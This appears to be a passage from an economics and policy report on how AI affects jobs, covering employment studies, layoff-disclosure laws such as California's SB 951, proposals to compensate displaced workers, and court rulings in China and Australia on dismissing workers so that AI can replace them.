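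Denmark has better data for tracking individual workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, to official monthly records of pay and hours. It compares changes in pay and hours among people and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes among those that did not. If both groups' earnings rise by 4%, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero.

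Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%, even though most Danish employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some way. Workers reported getting more done, and many had new tasks connected with AI. However, the records used in the study end in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents.

### Why the studies disagree

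The studies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no general loss of jobs, and the Budget Lab's measure could easily miss the decline they found among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 4% of the workforce, losing 19% of them would change the overall mix of jobs by less than one percentage point.

The Danish results are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the American gap has widened since 2024. Another reason may be that Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared whole occupations. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, users and non-users are affected alike, and comparing them would miss the effect. But a comparison of occupations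 can also pick up other changes that affected the AI-exposed ones, such as the end of the pandemic boom in software.

Education makes the dispute hard to settle. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need a degree, so a job market that is weak for graduates for other reasons could look like an effect of AI. Comparing graduates only with other graduates removes that error. But if AI harms young graduates because it can do what they learned at university, that comparison also removes part of the real effect.

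### Unemployment and labour's share of income

AI has not caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, and the layoff rate was steady in October.

The job market is somewhat weaker than the low unemployment rate suggests. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported a loss of 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by about one million in a year. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so they exclude anyone who gives up. Yet even if all one million had stayed and failed to find jobs, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of the fall in the labour force.

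Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that openings rose in October in finance and professional services, two fields where AI can do many of the tasks. That is mildly reassuring, but more openings may not mean more hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

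Workers can also become worse off while keeping their jobs. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7%. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

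Economists would expect labour's share of income to fall if machines were taking over work. But the share was already falling in the early 2000s, and economists also blame weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people. The share can also fall without any layoffs if profits rise faster than wages, as they may at companies that sell chips and computing power.

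### So-so automation

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation can reduce or increase the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the direct loss of demand when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect raises demand because production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left for other things, and employers need people for the tasks that remain. Over time, technology also creates new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

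Workers fare worst when a machine is only just good enough to replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" technology and give automated customer service as one example. Such technology displaces as many people as a much better machine would, but saves too little to create much work elsewhere.

Suppose a firm fills orders that each take two hours of work, one to process and one to pack, at $20 an hour. It charges what an order costs, and halving the price would quadruple its sales. The firm then automates the processing, using either a so-so machine that costs $19 an order or an excellent one that costs $5:

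| | Before | So-so machine | Excellent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per order | $40 | $39 | $25 |
| Orders per day | 1,000 | 1,052 | 2,560 |
| Hours of human work per day | 2,000 | 1,052 | 2,560 |

The so-so machine removes nearly half of the work and saves customers only $1 an order. The excellent machine replaces people in the same task, but the firm ends up needing more people because customers respond strongly to the lower price. If they didn't, the excellent machine would also reduce employment at the firm, though customers would have an extra $15 per order to spend elsewhere.

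More capable AI is therefore not always worse for workers, at least while there are still plenty of tasks only people can do. If AI could also pack the orders, a lower price would bring in more orders without creating more work for people.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which each firm saves money by replacing staff, but all firms share the loss of those workers' spending.

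Suppose ten competing firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do any of the jobs for $15,000. The first job costs $500 to hand over to AI, the second $1,000 and so on, because each is harder than the last. Workers spend half of their income at these ten firms. A dismissed worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits. Each dismissal therefore takes this much from the ten firms' sales:

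50% × 70% × $50,000 = $17,500

The firm that dismisses the worker bears only a tenth of that, or $1,750, and the other nine lose $15,750 between them. This is what happens as a firm replaces more people:

| Job replaced | Saving after the handover cost | Firm's own lost sales | Net gain for the firm | Net gain for all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $34,500 | $1,750 | $32,750 | $17,000 |
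| 35th | $17,500 | $1,750 | $15,750 | $0 |
| 50th | $10,000 | $1,750 | $8,250 | −$7,500 |
| 66th | $2,000 | $1,750 | $250 | −$15,500 |

Each firm replaces 66 workers, although the ten firms together would do best if each stopped at 35. Compared with no automation at any firm, each firm makes $49,500 more if all ten replace 66 workers and $297,500 more if all ten stop at 35.

The firms can foresee this and still not avoid it. A firm that stopped at 35 while the others went on to 66 would earn about $240,000 less than if it joined them, and every firm would have a reason to break an agreement to stop. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and so would stop at 35.

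Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax on each automated job would change a firm's decision, but a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not, because neither changes what the firm gains from replacing one more worker. In this example, a tax of $15,750 per job, the amount that each dismissal costs the other nine firms, would make every firm stop at 35.

The result depends heavily on how much of their pay dismissed workers recover. If they recovered 75% instead of 30%, each firm would replace 68 people and the best number for the group would be 57, so the excess would shrink from 31 jobs to 11. If they quickly found equally good jobs, there would be no excess. With unemployment at 4%, most people who lose a job can probably find another, though often at lower pay.

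The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products. In practice, companies are spending heavily on AI, and Rainey says that investment helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the problem remains in a version of the model where owners spend some of their profit. A central bank could also lower interest rates to replace some of the lost demand, but that might not help the same firms or workers.

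A more basic objection concerns how the model measures harm. The firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, so when spending falls, their prices fall too. That hurts their owners but helps everyone who still buys from them. The number of layoffs that is best for the ten firms maximises their joint profit, and firms that agreed on it would be acting somewhat like a cartel. The model gives a good reason why firms might automate more than suits them as a group, but whether they automate more than is good for society depends on how much weight lower prices deserve against lost wages.

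### Forecasts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known pessimistic forecast in May 2025, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Dorsey predicted in February 2026 that most companies would reach the same conclusion about staffing as Block within a year. Ten months later, total announced job cuts are well below 2025 levels, which offers little support for his prediction.

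*How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) predicted that AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers if companies adopted it widely, but would raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point while those workers looked for new jobs. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

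Speed explains much of the distance between these forecasts. As a rough rule, the rise in unemployment equals the share of workers displaced each year times the number of years each takes to find a new job. Assume that the search takes nine months:

| Workers displaced | Period | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 10 years | 0.65% × 0.75 = 0.5 points |
| 6.5% | 2 years | 3.25% × 0.75 = 2.4 points |
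| 8% | Every year | 8% × 0.75 = 6 points |

Only the scenario in the last row would raise unemployment from 4% to Amodei's lower figure of 10%. In that scenario, about 14 million Americans would be displaced each year, nearly 90 times the rate at which employers now attribute job cuts to AI. If competition for jobs lengthened each search to 18 months, displacing about 7 million a year would be enough to reach 10%.

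Forecasts of small effects also have a weakness, because they rely on what AI could do when economists made them. In 2024 Acemoglu used experiments with early chatbots to estimate that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. By late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Employers have changed how they work more slowly than AI has improved, and the employment data reflect what employers have done so far.

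## Laws that make employers report AI layoffs, and proposals to compensate workers

Economists know little about why American employers cut jobs, partly because employers have rarely had to tell the government. New York began asking them about automation in 2025, and Connecticut and California passed laws on the subject in 2026. All three states attach the question to the WARN notice, which larger employers already have to file before a mass layoff.

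### What a WARN notice is

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give workers, the state and the local government 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or the closure of a site with 50 or more jobs. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if it removes at least 500 people at one site, or if it removes 50 to 499 people who make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff. A company with 1,000 full-time employees in one office can therefore dismiss 300 of them without federal notice.

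An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits. No federal agency enforces the Act, so the workers have to sue. Class actions suit these cases because everyone in the layoff has much the same claim.

California's version, Cal/WARN, covers more layoffs. *SB 951* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that it applies to employers with 75 or more staff, including part-timers, and to any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days. The state can also fine an employer up to $500 for each day of the violation, unless the employer pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks. If an employer dismissed 200 people, each earning $6,000 a month, without warning, two months' back pay would come to about $2.4 million, while the fine for 60 days would be at most $30,000.

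### Three disclosure rules

New York changed its layoff reporting form in March 2025 without passing a new law. Connecticut's rule is part of Public Act 26-15, a broader AI law that the governor signed in June 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires the most detail.

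| State | In force | Which layoffs | What the employer must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | March 2025 | Those that need a state notice, generally 25 or more people if they are a third of the site's staff, or 250 or more | Whether automation is a reason and, if so, which technology |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Those that need a WARN notice | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or another technological change |
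| California | 1 January 2027 | Those that need a Cal/WARN notice and that automation caused "in whole or in substantial part" | Number, occupation and location of the jobs; the tasks that technology will take over; the type of system |

Before SB 951, employers already had to send written notices of mass layoffs, whatever the reason. The law only adds to what some notices must contain, including the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. Some press reports describe this inaccurately. For example, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that employers must send written notices if AI is responsible for mass layoffs.

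The full text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) contains no start date, but bills signed this session normally become law on 1 January 2027, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce. Giella gives the start date as July 2027, which is when SB 947, a separate law on automated dismissals, takes effect, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

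New York and Connecticut post layoff notices online. California's Employment Development Department must also publish a summary of the AI-related notices and a quarterly statewide summary of the displacement they report.

An employer risks little by giving a false answer. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that SB 951 leaves Cal/WARN's penalties unchanged, and those penalties are for failing to give notice. Workers could argue that a notice without the required details doesn't count as notice, and if a court agreed, the employer could owe back pay. New York's question has no penalty of its own either. Lying to a state agency can be a crime under general law, but it would be hard to convict an employer that had several reasons for a layoff and left out automation.

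SB 951 was originally much stronger. An early version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of any automation layoff affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). At larger employers, displaced workers would have had the first chance to bid for other jobs. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

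The loss of the hiring rule matters most for the data, because layoff notices cannot show the drop in hiring of young people that ADP's payroll records suggest. The final law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The report needs to include only one of four listed items, so the department could comply by summarising existing research.

### No New York notice cites AI

Giella reports that no New York employer cited AI in a WARN notice in the year after the form changed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed SB 951, told California legislators that employers had filed more than 160 notices and attributed none solely to AI. That wording allows for notices that named AI as one of several reasons, but by Giella's account there were none of those either. Neither cites a state tally, and that year, which began in March 2025, ended well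 before AI-attributed cuts surged in November 2026.

AI may have caused no large layoffs in New York, or it may have caused some that employers did not attribute to it. If 1% of large layoffs were due to AI and every employer answered honestly, the chance of finding none in 160 notices would be about 20%. If the true share were 5%, it would be about one in 3,700. In the Challenger count, AI accounted for just under 5% of announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. That is a share of jobs, not notices, so a few very large employers could account for it with very few notices.

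So employers either exaggerate AI's role in public or play it down on the form, and they have reasons to do both. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, cited by the Assembly committee, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers have no investors to impress when they fill in a state form, and answering "yes" may bring bad publicity or questions from a union. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers also lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

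The survey makes the first reading more plausible, because a company can call its layoffs AI-driven in a press release and then truthfully tell the state that no machine has taken over the work. But a vaguely worded question with no penalty attached would also produce no "yes" answers. Comparing what each company told investors with what it told the state about the same job cuts would be a better test than counting notices.

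### A company that cuts 200 posts

Suppose a Californian company with 1,000 employees at one site dismisses 200 of them in March 2027, having spent heavily on AI over the previous year. It has to give a Cal/WARN notice in any case. Whether it also has to mention AI depends on why each job went:

| Jobs cut | Reason | Is technology replacing or automating the post? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 support agents | A chatbot now answers their calls | Yes |
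| 50 programmers | Colleagues with AI tools can do their share of the work | Disputed |
| 50 office staff | The company needs the money for computing power | No |
| 40 sales staff | Sales have fallen | No |

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) paraphrases the test as whether technology "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement. The Act's phrase, "in whole or in substantial part", is a little looser, because a substantial part can be well under half. SB 951 doesn't define the phrase. In California injury cases, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. If courts apply that meaning here, the 60 support agents, 30% of the total, are probably enough to trigger disclosure. If they require automation to be the main reason for the whole layoff, the company may not have to mention AI.

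The programmers are the hardest group to classify. No program does any programmer's whole job, so the company can say it reorganised the team. The workers can answer that technology automated a third of the team's tasks and the company cut a third of the team. The notice should report 110 jobs if the workers are right and 60 if the company is.

The test does not cover the 50 office staff, although they lost their jobs because of AI. This gap could exclude some of the largest layoffs that people associate with AI. The Assembly committee cites press reports that Oracle dismissed about 30,000 people worldwide in March 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure. A company can also avoid the law by spreading out its layoffs, since dismissing 40 people a month for five months never reaches the threshold of 50 in 30 days.

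### The employers' objections

In April 2026, CalChamber (2026) put SB 951 on its list of "cost drivers", warning that the bill would greatly expand the notices employers must give when technology reduces their staff. That objection was reasonable for the early version, but the enacted law adds a few lines to a notice employers already have to write, so the direct cost should be small.

A coalition led by the chamber also argued that the bill was premature, and that legislators should wait for the results of a review of Cal/WARN in light of AI, which Newsom had ordered in May 2026. The unions replied that legislators could not design good policy without reliable local data, and that collecting it was "a small, but crucial first step". The two positions are closer than they look, because a review of how AI affects layoffs needs the kind of data that the bill would produce.

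The Silicon Valley Leadership Group made a better argument against an earlier draft, which covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by automation. The group said this would be nearly impossible to establish because business decisions usually have several causes. The committee agreed and added "or in substantial part". The change makes it harder for employers to avoid reporting by citing another cause, but it also makes the boundary vaguer, so two companies with identical layoffs may honestly give different answers. The state could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples.

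After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the sponsor of SB 951, presented it as part of a package of "first-in-the-nation" laws. SB 951 is the first to require this much detail, but New York had asked about automation 18 months earlier.

### The federal bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Under the bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs connected with AI, and the department would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover shifts in hiring and retraining, so the bill could fill the gap that California left.

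On 3 December 2026, Giella still described it as a bill before Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Wage insurance

A layoff notice gives workers time to look for another job but no money. Newsom's May order asked state agencies to review severance pay and other support for displaced workers. It also told them to explore redirecting revenue from AI firms towards the "public good", according to Reed Smith's *What’s new in California’s response to AI workforce disruption*. Economists have studied several ways to compensate displaced workers, mostly those who lost jobs to imports.

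Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The United States has run a small scheme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. The new job had to pay less than $50,000 a year. A 55-year-old whose pay fell from $50,000 to $36,000 would receive $7,000 a year and reach the maximum after about 17 months.

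Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared displaced workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference at 50 is good evidence of the scheme's effect. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job over the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 more over four years. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the extra earnings to less time without work. They also estimate that the scheme paid for itself, because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in unemployment benefits.

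A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, found a smaller effect. It offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who did so by about four percentage points and barely reduced spending on unemployment benefits. The sample was not limited to older workers, who tend to stay unemployed longest and so may have the most to gain.

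Wage insurance would have a modest cost at the current scale of reported AI layoffs. If all 142,393 people in Challenger's count for 2026 drew the maximum of $10,000, it would cost $1.4 billion. But it pays nothing to people who find no work, and it can't help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The American wage insurance scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962. TAA mainly pays for retraining and extends workers' income support while they study. A group of workers, their union or their employer must petition the Department of Labor, which investigates whether trade contributed importantly to the job losses. The programme stopped admitting new groups in July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed.

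Evaluations of TAA disagree sharply. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) summarised a large official study that matched TAA participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits. Participants earned less while they trained, and in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The estimated net cost to society was about $54,000 per participant.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found the opposite by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict government investigators. Some investigators approve many more petitions than others, and petitions are assigned to them almost by chance, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Workers who got TAA gave up about $10,000 in income while training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years, though by then they were no longer earning more per year.

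Hyman's estimate is probably more reliable. People who lose their jobs because a whole industry is shrinking have worse prospects than others with the same age, schooling and past pay, so the matched comparison could make TAA look harmful even if it helped. The official study also followed people for only four years, into the weak job market after the 2008 financial crisis. Still, the fading gains suggest that newly learned skills don't stay valuable for long, which could be a bigger problem if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

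TAA provided very little aid compared with the damage from trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that when Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker in an area, government payments to its residents rose by about $58 per person. Only 23 cents of that came from TAA. Most of the rest was disability, retirement and medical benefits, which people could get without proving that they had lost their jobs because of imports.

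A version of TAA for AI would need similar proof, and investigators would face the same arguments as the company with 200 job cuts. But if ticking the AI box gave departing staff access to publicly funded training, many employers would gladly tick it, perhaps even when AI had little to do with the layoffs. Covering every displaced worker would avoid the need to prove that AI caused a layoff. President Obama proposed wage insurance on that basis in 2016, for workers with at least three years in their old jobs, but Congress did not adopt it.

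### Taxing automation

An automation tax could pay for such programmes and discourage some layoffs. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" in 2025, and a tax on each automated job is the remedy in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of lost spending. Supporters say that the tax system favours machines over workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on American labour was 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. This gap may lead an employer to replace a worker with software even when the software is no cheaper before tax.

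The oldest objection to taxing robots comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971), who showed that a government with a full set of other taxes should not tax the things firms use to produce. Such taxes shrink total output, and the government could help people who lose out more cheaply by taxing incomes and spending. Real governments have fewer options, since they cannot set a separate income tax for each occupation that machines threaten. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, 2023) allowed for this and found that a tax on robots could be justified, but only at 1% to 3.7%.

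A tax that small would raise some money but save few jobs. In the earlier ten-firm example, where AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000, a 3.7% tax adds $555 to the cost of the AI, but stopping the excess layoffs took a tax of $15,750 per job. Neither figure is a recommended rate for AI, because Costinot and Werning used evidence on industrial robots and were concerned with inequality, while the ten-firm model is about sales that firms take from one another.

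Taxing automation can also hurt workers at the firms that automate. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and increased employment by about 10% on average. But firms that did not adopt robots lost jobs as their rivals grew, so total employment may not have risen. If only one country taxed automation, its firms might also lose orders to foreign firms that could automate without paying the tax.

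Deciding what to tax is difficult in practice. A robot arm is easy to count, but a company may use the same AI subscription to replace a support agent, help a lawyer and design a product that creates new jobs. Taxing the subscription penalises all of these uses. Taxing only replaced jobs depends on employers admitting which jobs they have replaced, and New York's employers have admitted none, even though they would pay nothing for doing so. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo prefer lowering taxes on labour and raising them on capital, which would reduce the incentive to automate without anyone having to decide why a particular job disappeared.

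## Courts on dismissing workers to replace them with AI

California's SB 951 requires employers to explain some AI layoffs but still allows them. Dismissal law can make the dismissal itself unlawful. Employers in China and Australia need a legally accepted reason to dismiss a worker, and workers in both countries have won money from employers who said AI could do their jobs. Most American employers need no reason, so a dismissed worker has to find another ground for suing, usually discrimination.

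### A quality checker in Hangzhou

In November 2022 a man the court named only as Zhou became a quality assurance supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, China, on 25,000 yuan (about $3,600) a month. He checked and corrected the answers that large language models gave to users, and filtered out illegal or private material. About two years later the company decided AI could do the checking. It offered him a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, a cut of 40%.

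Zhou was 35 and had a mortgage, a young son and parents to support, according to *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (张, 沈 and colleagues, 2026). He refused the post, and in January 2025 the company told him it was ending his contract. It offered him 311,695 yuan, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, but he wanted more.

In China, labour disputes must go to arbitration before a court will hear them. The arbitrators ruled for Zhou. The company sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost. It lost again on appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026.

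A Chinese employer can dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong only on grounds listed in the Labour Contract Law. Zhou's employer relied on Article 40(3), which has three conditions:

- There has been a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract rested.
- The change makes the contract impossible to perform.
- The employer has consulted the worker about new terms, and they could not agree.

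An employer that meets all three conditions can end the contract by giving 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. Either way, it must also pay severance of about one month's pay for each year of service.

The company argued that AI was the major change, but the appeal court said the phrase typically covers events such as a relocation or a merger. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, quotes the court's finding that the company did not face "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The company also had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. It could have kept employing Zhou, but AI was cheaper. The court also held that offering Zhou a post with such a large pay cut was unreasonable.

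An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the normal severance. The court ordered the company to pay Zhou 261,695 yuan, according to 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026). It is unclear how this sum relates to the 311,695 yuan the company had offered.

### Beijing and Guangzhou

An earlier case in Beijing had the same result. A man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year under Article 40(3). He won in arbitration and then in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

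Beijing's courts and arbitrators had already defined a major change as one that the parties could not have foreseen when they signed the contract. 北京日报's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025) lists their examples, including natural disasters and changes in the law that force a company to move or stop production. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own choice, and that the company had shifted an ordinary business risk onto Liu by dismissing him.

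The argument about choice is stronger than the argument about foresight, since few people in 2009 could have predicted that AI would be collecting map data by 2024. The company decided to change its methods, unlike a company hit by a flood. It could reply that competition left it little choice, because rivals with cheaper maps would have taken its customers, but the arbitrators regarded keeping up with competitors as a normal part of running a business.

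The third case shows that workers do not always win at arbitration. A company in Guangzhou dismissed a graphic designer surnamed Wei after three years because AI drawing tools could do his work. The arbitrators sided with the company, and Wei won only when he went to court, according to 许 (2026), in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*. The company still employed designers to run whole projects, and it could not prove that it had offered Wei one of those posts, which he said he would have taken.

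Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, said in 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) that AI could count as a major change if its takeover of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. A translation agency might meet that test if its clients had all stopped paying for human translators, but it would not if it kept its clients and replaced its translators to raise profits.

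### What a "typical case" is worth

Chinese judgments do not bind other courts as American precedents do. The Supreme People's Court publishes a small number of "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to take into account in similar disputes. Courts and government agencies at many levels also publish "typical cases" to show how they think the law should work, but these rank below guiding cases and judges do not have to follow them. The Hangzhou court released Zhou's case in a batch of typical cases just before International Workers' Day, and Beijing's labour bureau released Liu's in a similar way in December 2025.

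The case carries more weight in practice than that suggests, at least locally. District judges in Hangzhou know that the court that published Zhou's case hears appeals against their decisions. Lawyers who advise employers in the city will probably treat the case as the rule. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, called it "precedent-setting" in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), which overstates its legal force.

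Officials choose which cases to publish, so published cases don't reliably show how often workers win. All three of these cases support the government's message that employers should adopt AI without causing mass unemployment.

### Automation remains legal

Zhou, Liu and Wei did not keep their jobs, though headlines such as Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) can give the impression that they did. An unlawfully dismissed worker in China can ask for the job back, but all three asked for money, and their former employers could go on using AI.

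The compensation may not deter employers for long. Wei's company had paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan, a month's wages, in place of notice. The court added about 35,000 yuan, or a little over four months' wages. If the AI tools cost little to run, the company saved that much in wages within half a year. Zhou's award equals about ten and a half months of his old salary.

Employers can also avoid the penalty altogether:

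- They can negotiate a departure that the worker accepts.
- They can retrain the worker or offer a comparable post. The Hangzhou court encouraged companies to try training first and to compensate for added costs such as a longer commute, according to CGTN (2026).
- They can let a fixed-term contract expire, usually with ordinary severance.
- They can use the procedure for large redundancies in Article 41, which lists major technological innovation as a valid reason.

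Article 41 applies when an employer cuts at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of its staff. The employer must try changing people's contracts before it cuts jobs. It must also explain the plan to the union or the staff 30 days ahead, consider their views and report to the labour bureau. Even so, a large company may find it easier to lawfully replace 20 people with AI than to replace one.

China's strict labour laws may also be poorly enforced. Eli Friedman of Cornell University said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state "does not have the capacity or, frankly, the interest" to enforce them rigorously. Zhou, at an age that many Chinese technology companies consider too old to hire, waited about 15 months for a final judgment. 张 and colleagues searched the national database of judgments and found only 12 disputes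 over AI replacing a worker. The true number must be higher, because the database leaves out settlements and disputes that end in arbitration, but Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes of all kinds in 2025. The rulings also do little for the more than 200 million Chinese in gig work, who mostly have no employment contract to enforce.

Stronger protection could also make employers reluctant to hire. If dismissing someone costs a year's pay, a company may use contractors or short contracts, or leave the post empty. That would hurt young people most. Nearly one in six Chinese aged 16 to 24 who wanted work in June 2026 could not find it. The rulings are too recent for anyone to have measured this effect. The closest evidence comes from American states whose courts began to limit employers' freedom to dismiss people in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006),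 David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found that one limit, which let workers enforce promises of job security that employers had only implied, reduced employment by a modest 0.8% to 1.7%. Two other limits had no clear effect.

### Australia: consult first

Australian law allows an employer to abolish a job, including because AI can do the work. An employee cannot claim unfair dismissal if the redundancy was genuine. A redundancy is genuine if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has carried out any consultation that an industrial award or workplace agreement requires, and could not reasonably have moved the employee to another job.

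LVL80, a Sydney supplier of tower cranes and hoists, lost an unfair dismissal case on consultation and redeployment. In September 2025 it began recruiting a senior lawyer, and its contracts administrator, who earned A$155,000 a year, worried that the new post would overlap with his. Less than three months later the company made him redundant, partly because AI could perform some of his functions. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports that the company held one meeting with him, of at most 30 minutes. He expressed interest in one of three vacant posts, although it paid much less. The company considered him unsuitable and dismissed him the same day.

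He told the Fair Work Commission that his duties still existed and colleagues had taken them over. Commissioner Sarah McKinnon agreed that colleagues had taken over some of his duties, but said this was common in redundancies and did not make the dismissal unlawful. She ruled for him because LVL80 had effectively made its decision before it spoke to him, and because he could have filled the vacancy.

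In both countries, the employer's handling of a lower-paid post counted against it. Zhou's employer offered him a post he did not want, with a large pay cut, while LVL80 refused to give its employee a lower-paid post that he was willing to take.

The Commission awarded him just under A$18,000, a third of it as a pension contribution. The award equalled about six weeks' salary; the legal maximum is 26 weeks' pay. A cybersecurity worker won far more for a similar failure to consult (Information Age, *Cybersecurity worker wins $56k over flawed redundancy*, 2026). In November 2026, however, the Commission rejected an accountant's claim because her redundancy was genuine (Santhebennur, *Accountant loses unfair dismissal claim, FWC rules 'genuine redundancy'*, 2026).

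### The United States: no reason needed

In every American state except Montana, employment is normally "at will", so the employer or the worker can end it at any time without giving a reason. Workers who can be dismissed only "for cause" are protected unless the employer has a reason that the law or their contract accepts. Some Americans have this protection through a union agreement, a civil service job or an individual contract, but most workers in private companies do not.

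Suppose AI takes over the work of an employee with six years' service, and her employer dismisses her that afternoon without discussing it:

| | China | Australia | Most of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dismissal unlawful? | Probably | Probably, if an award or agreement requires consultation | No, unless she has another ground |
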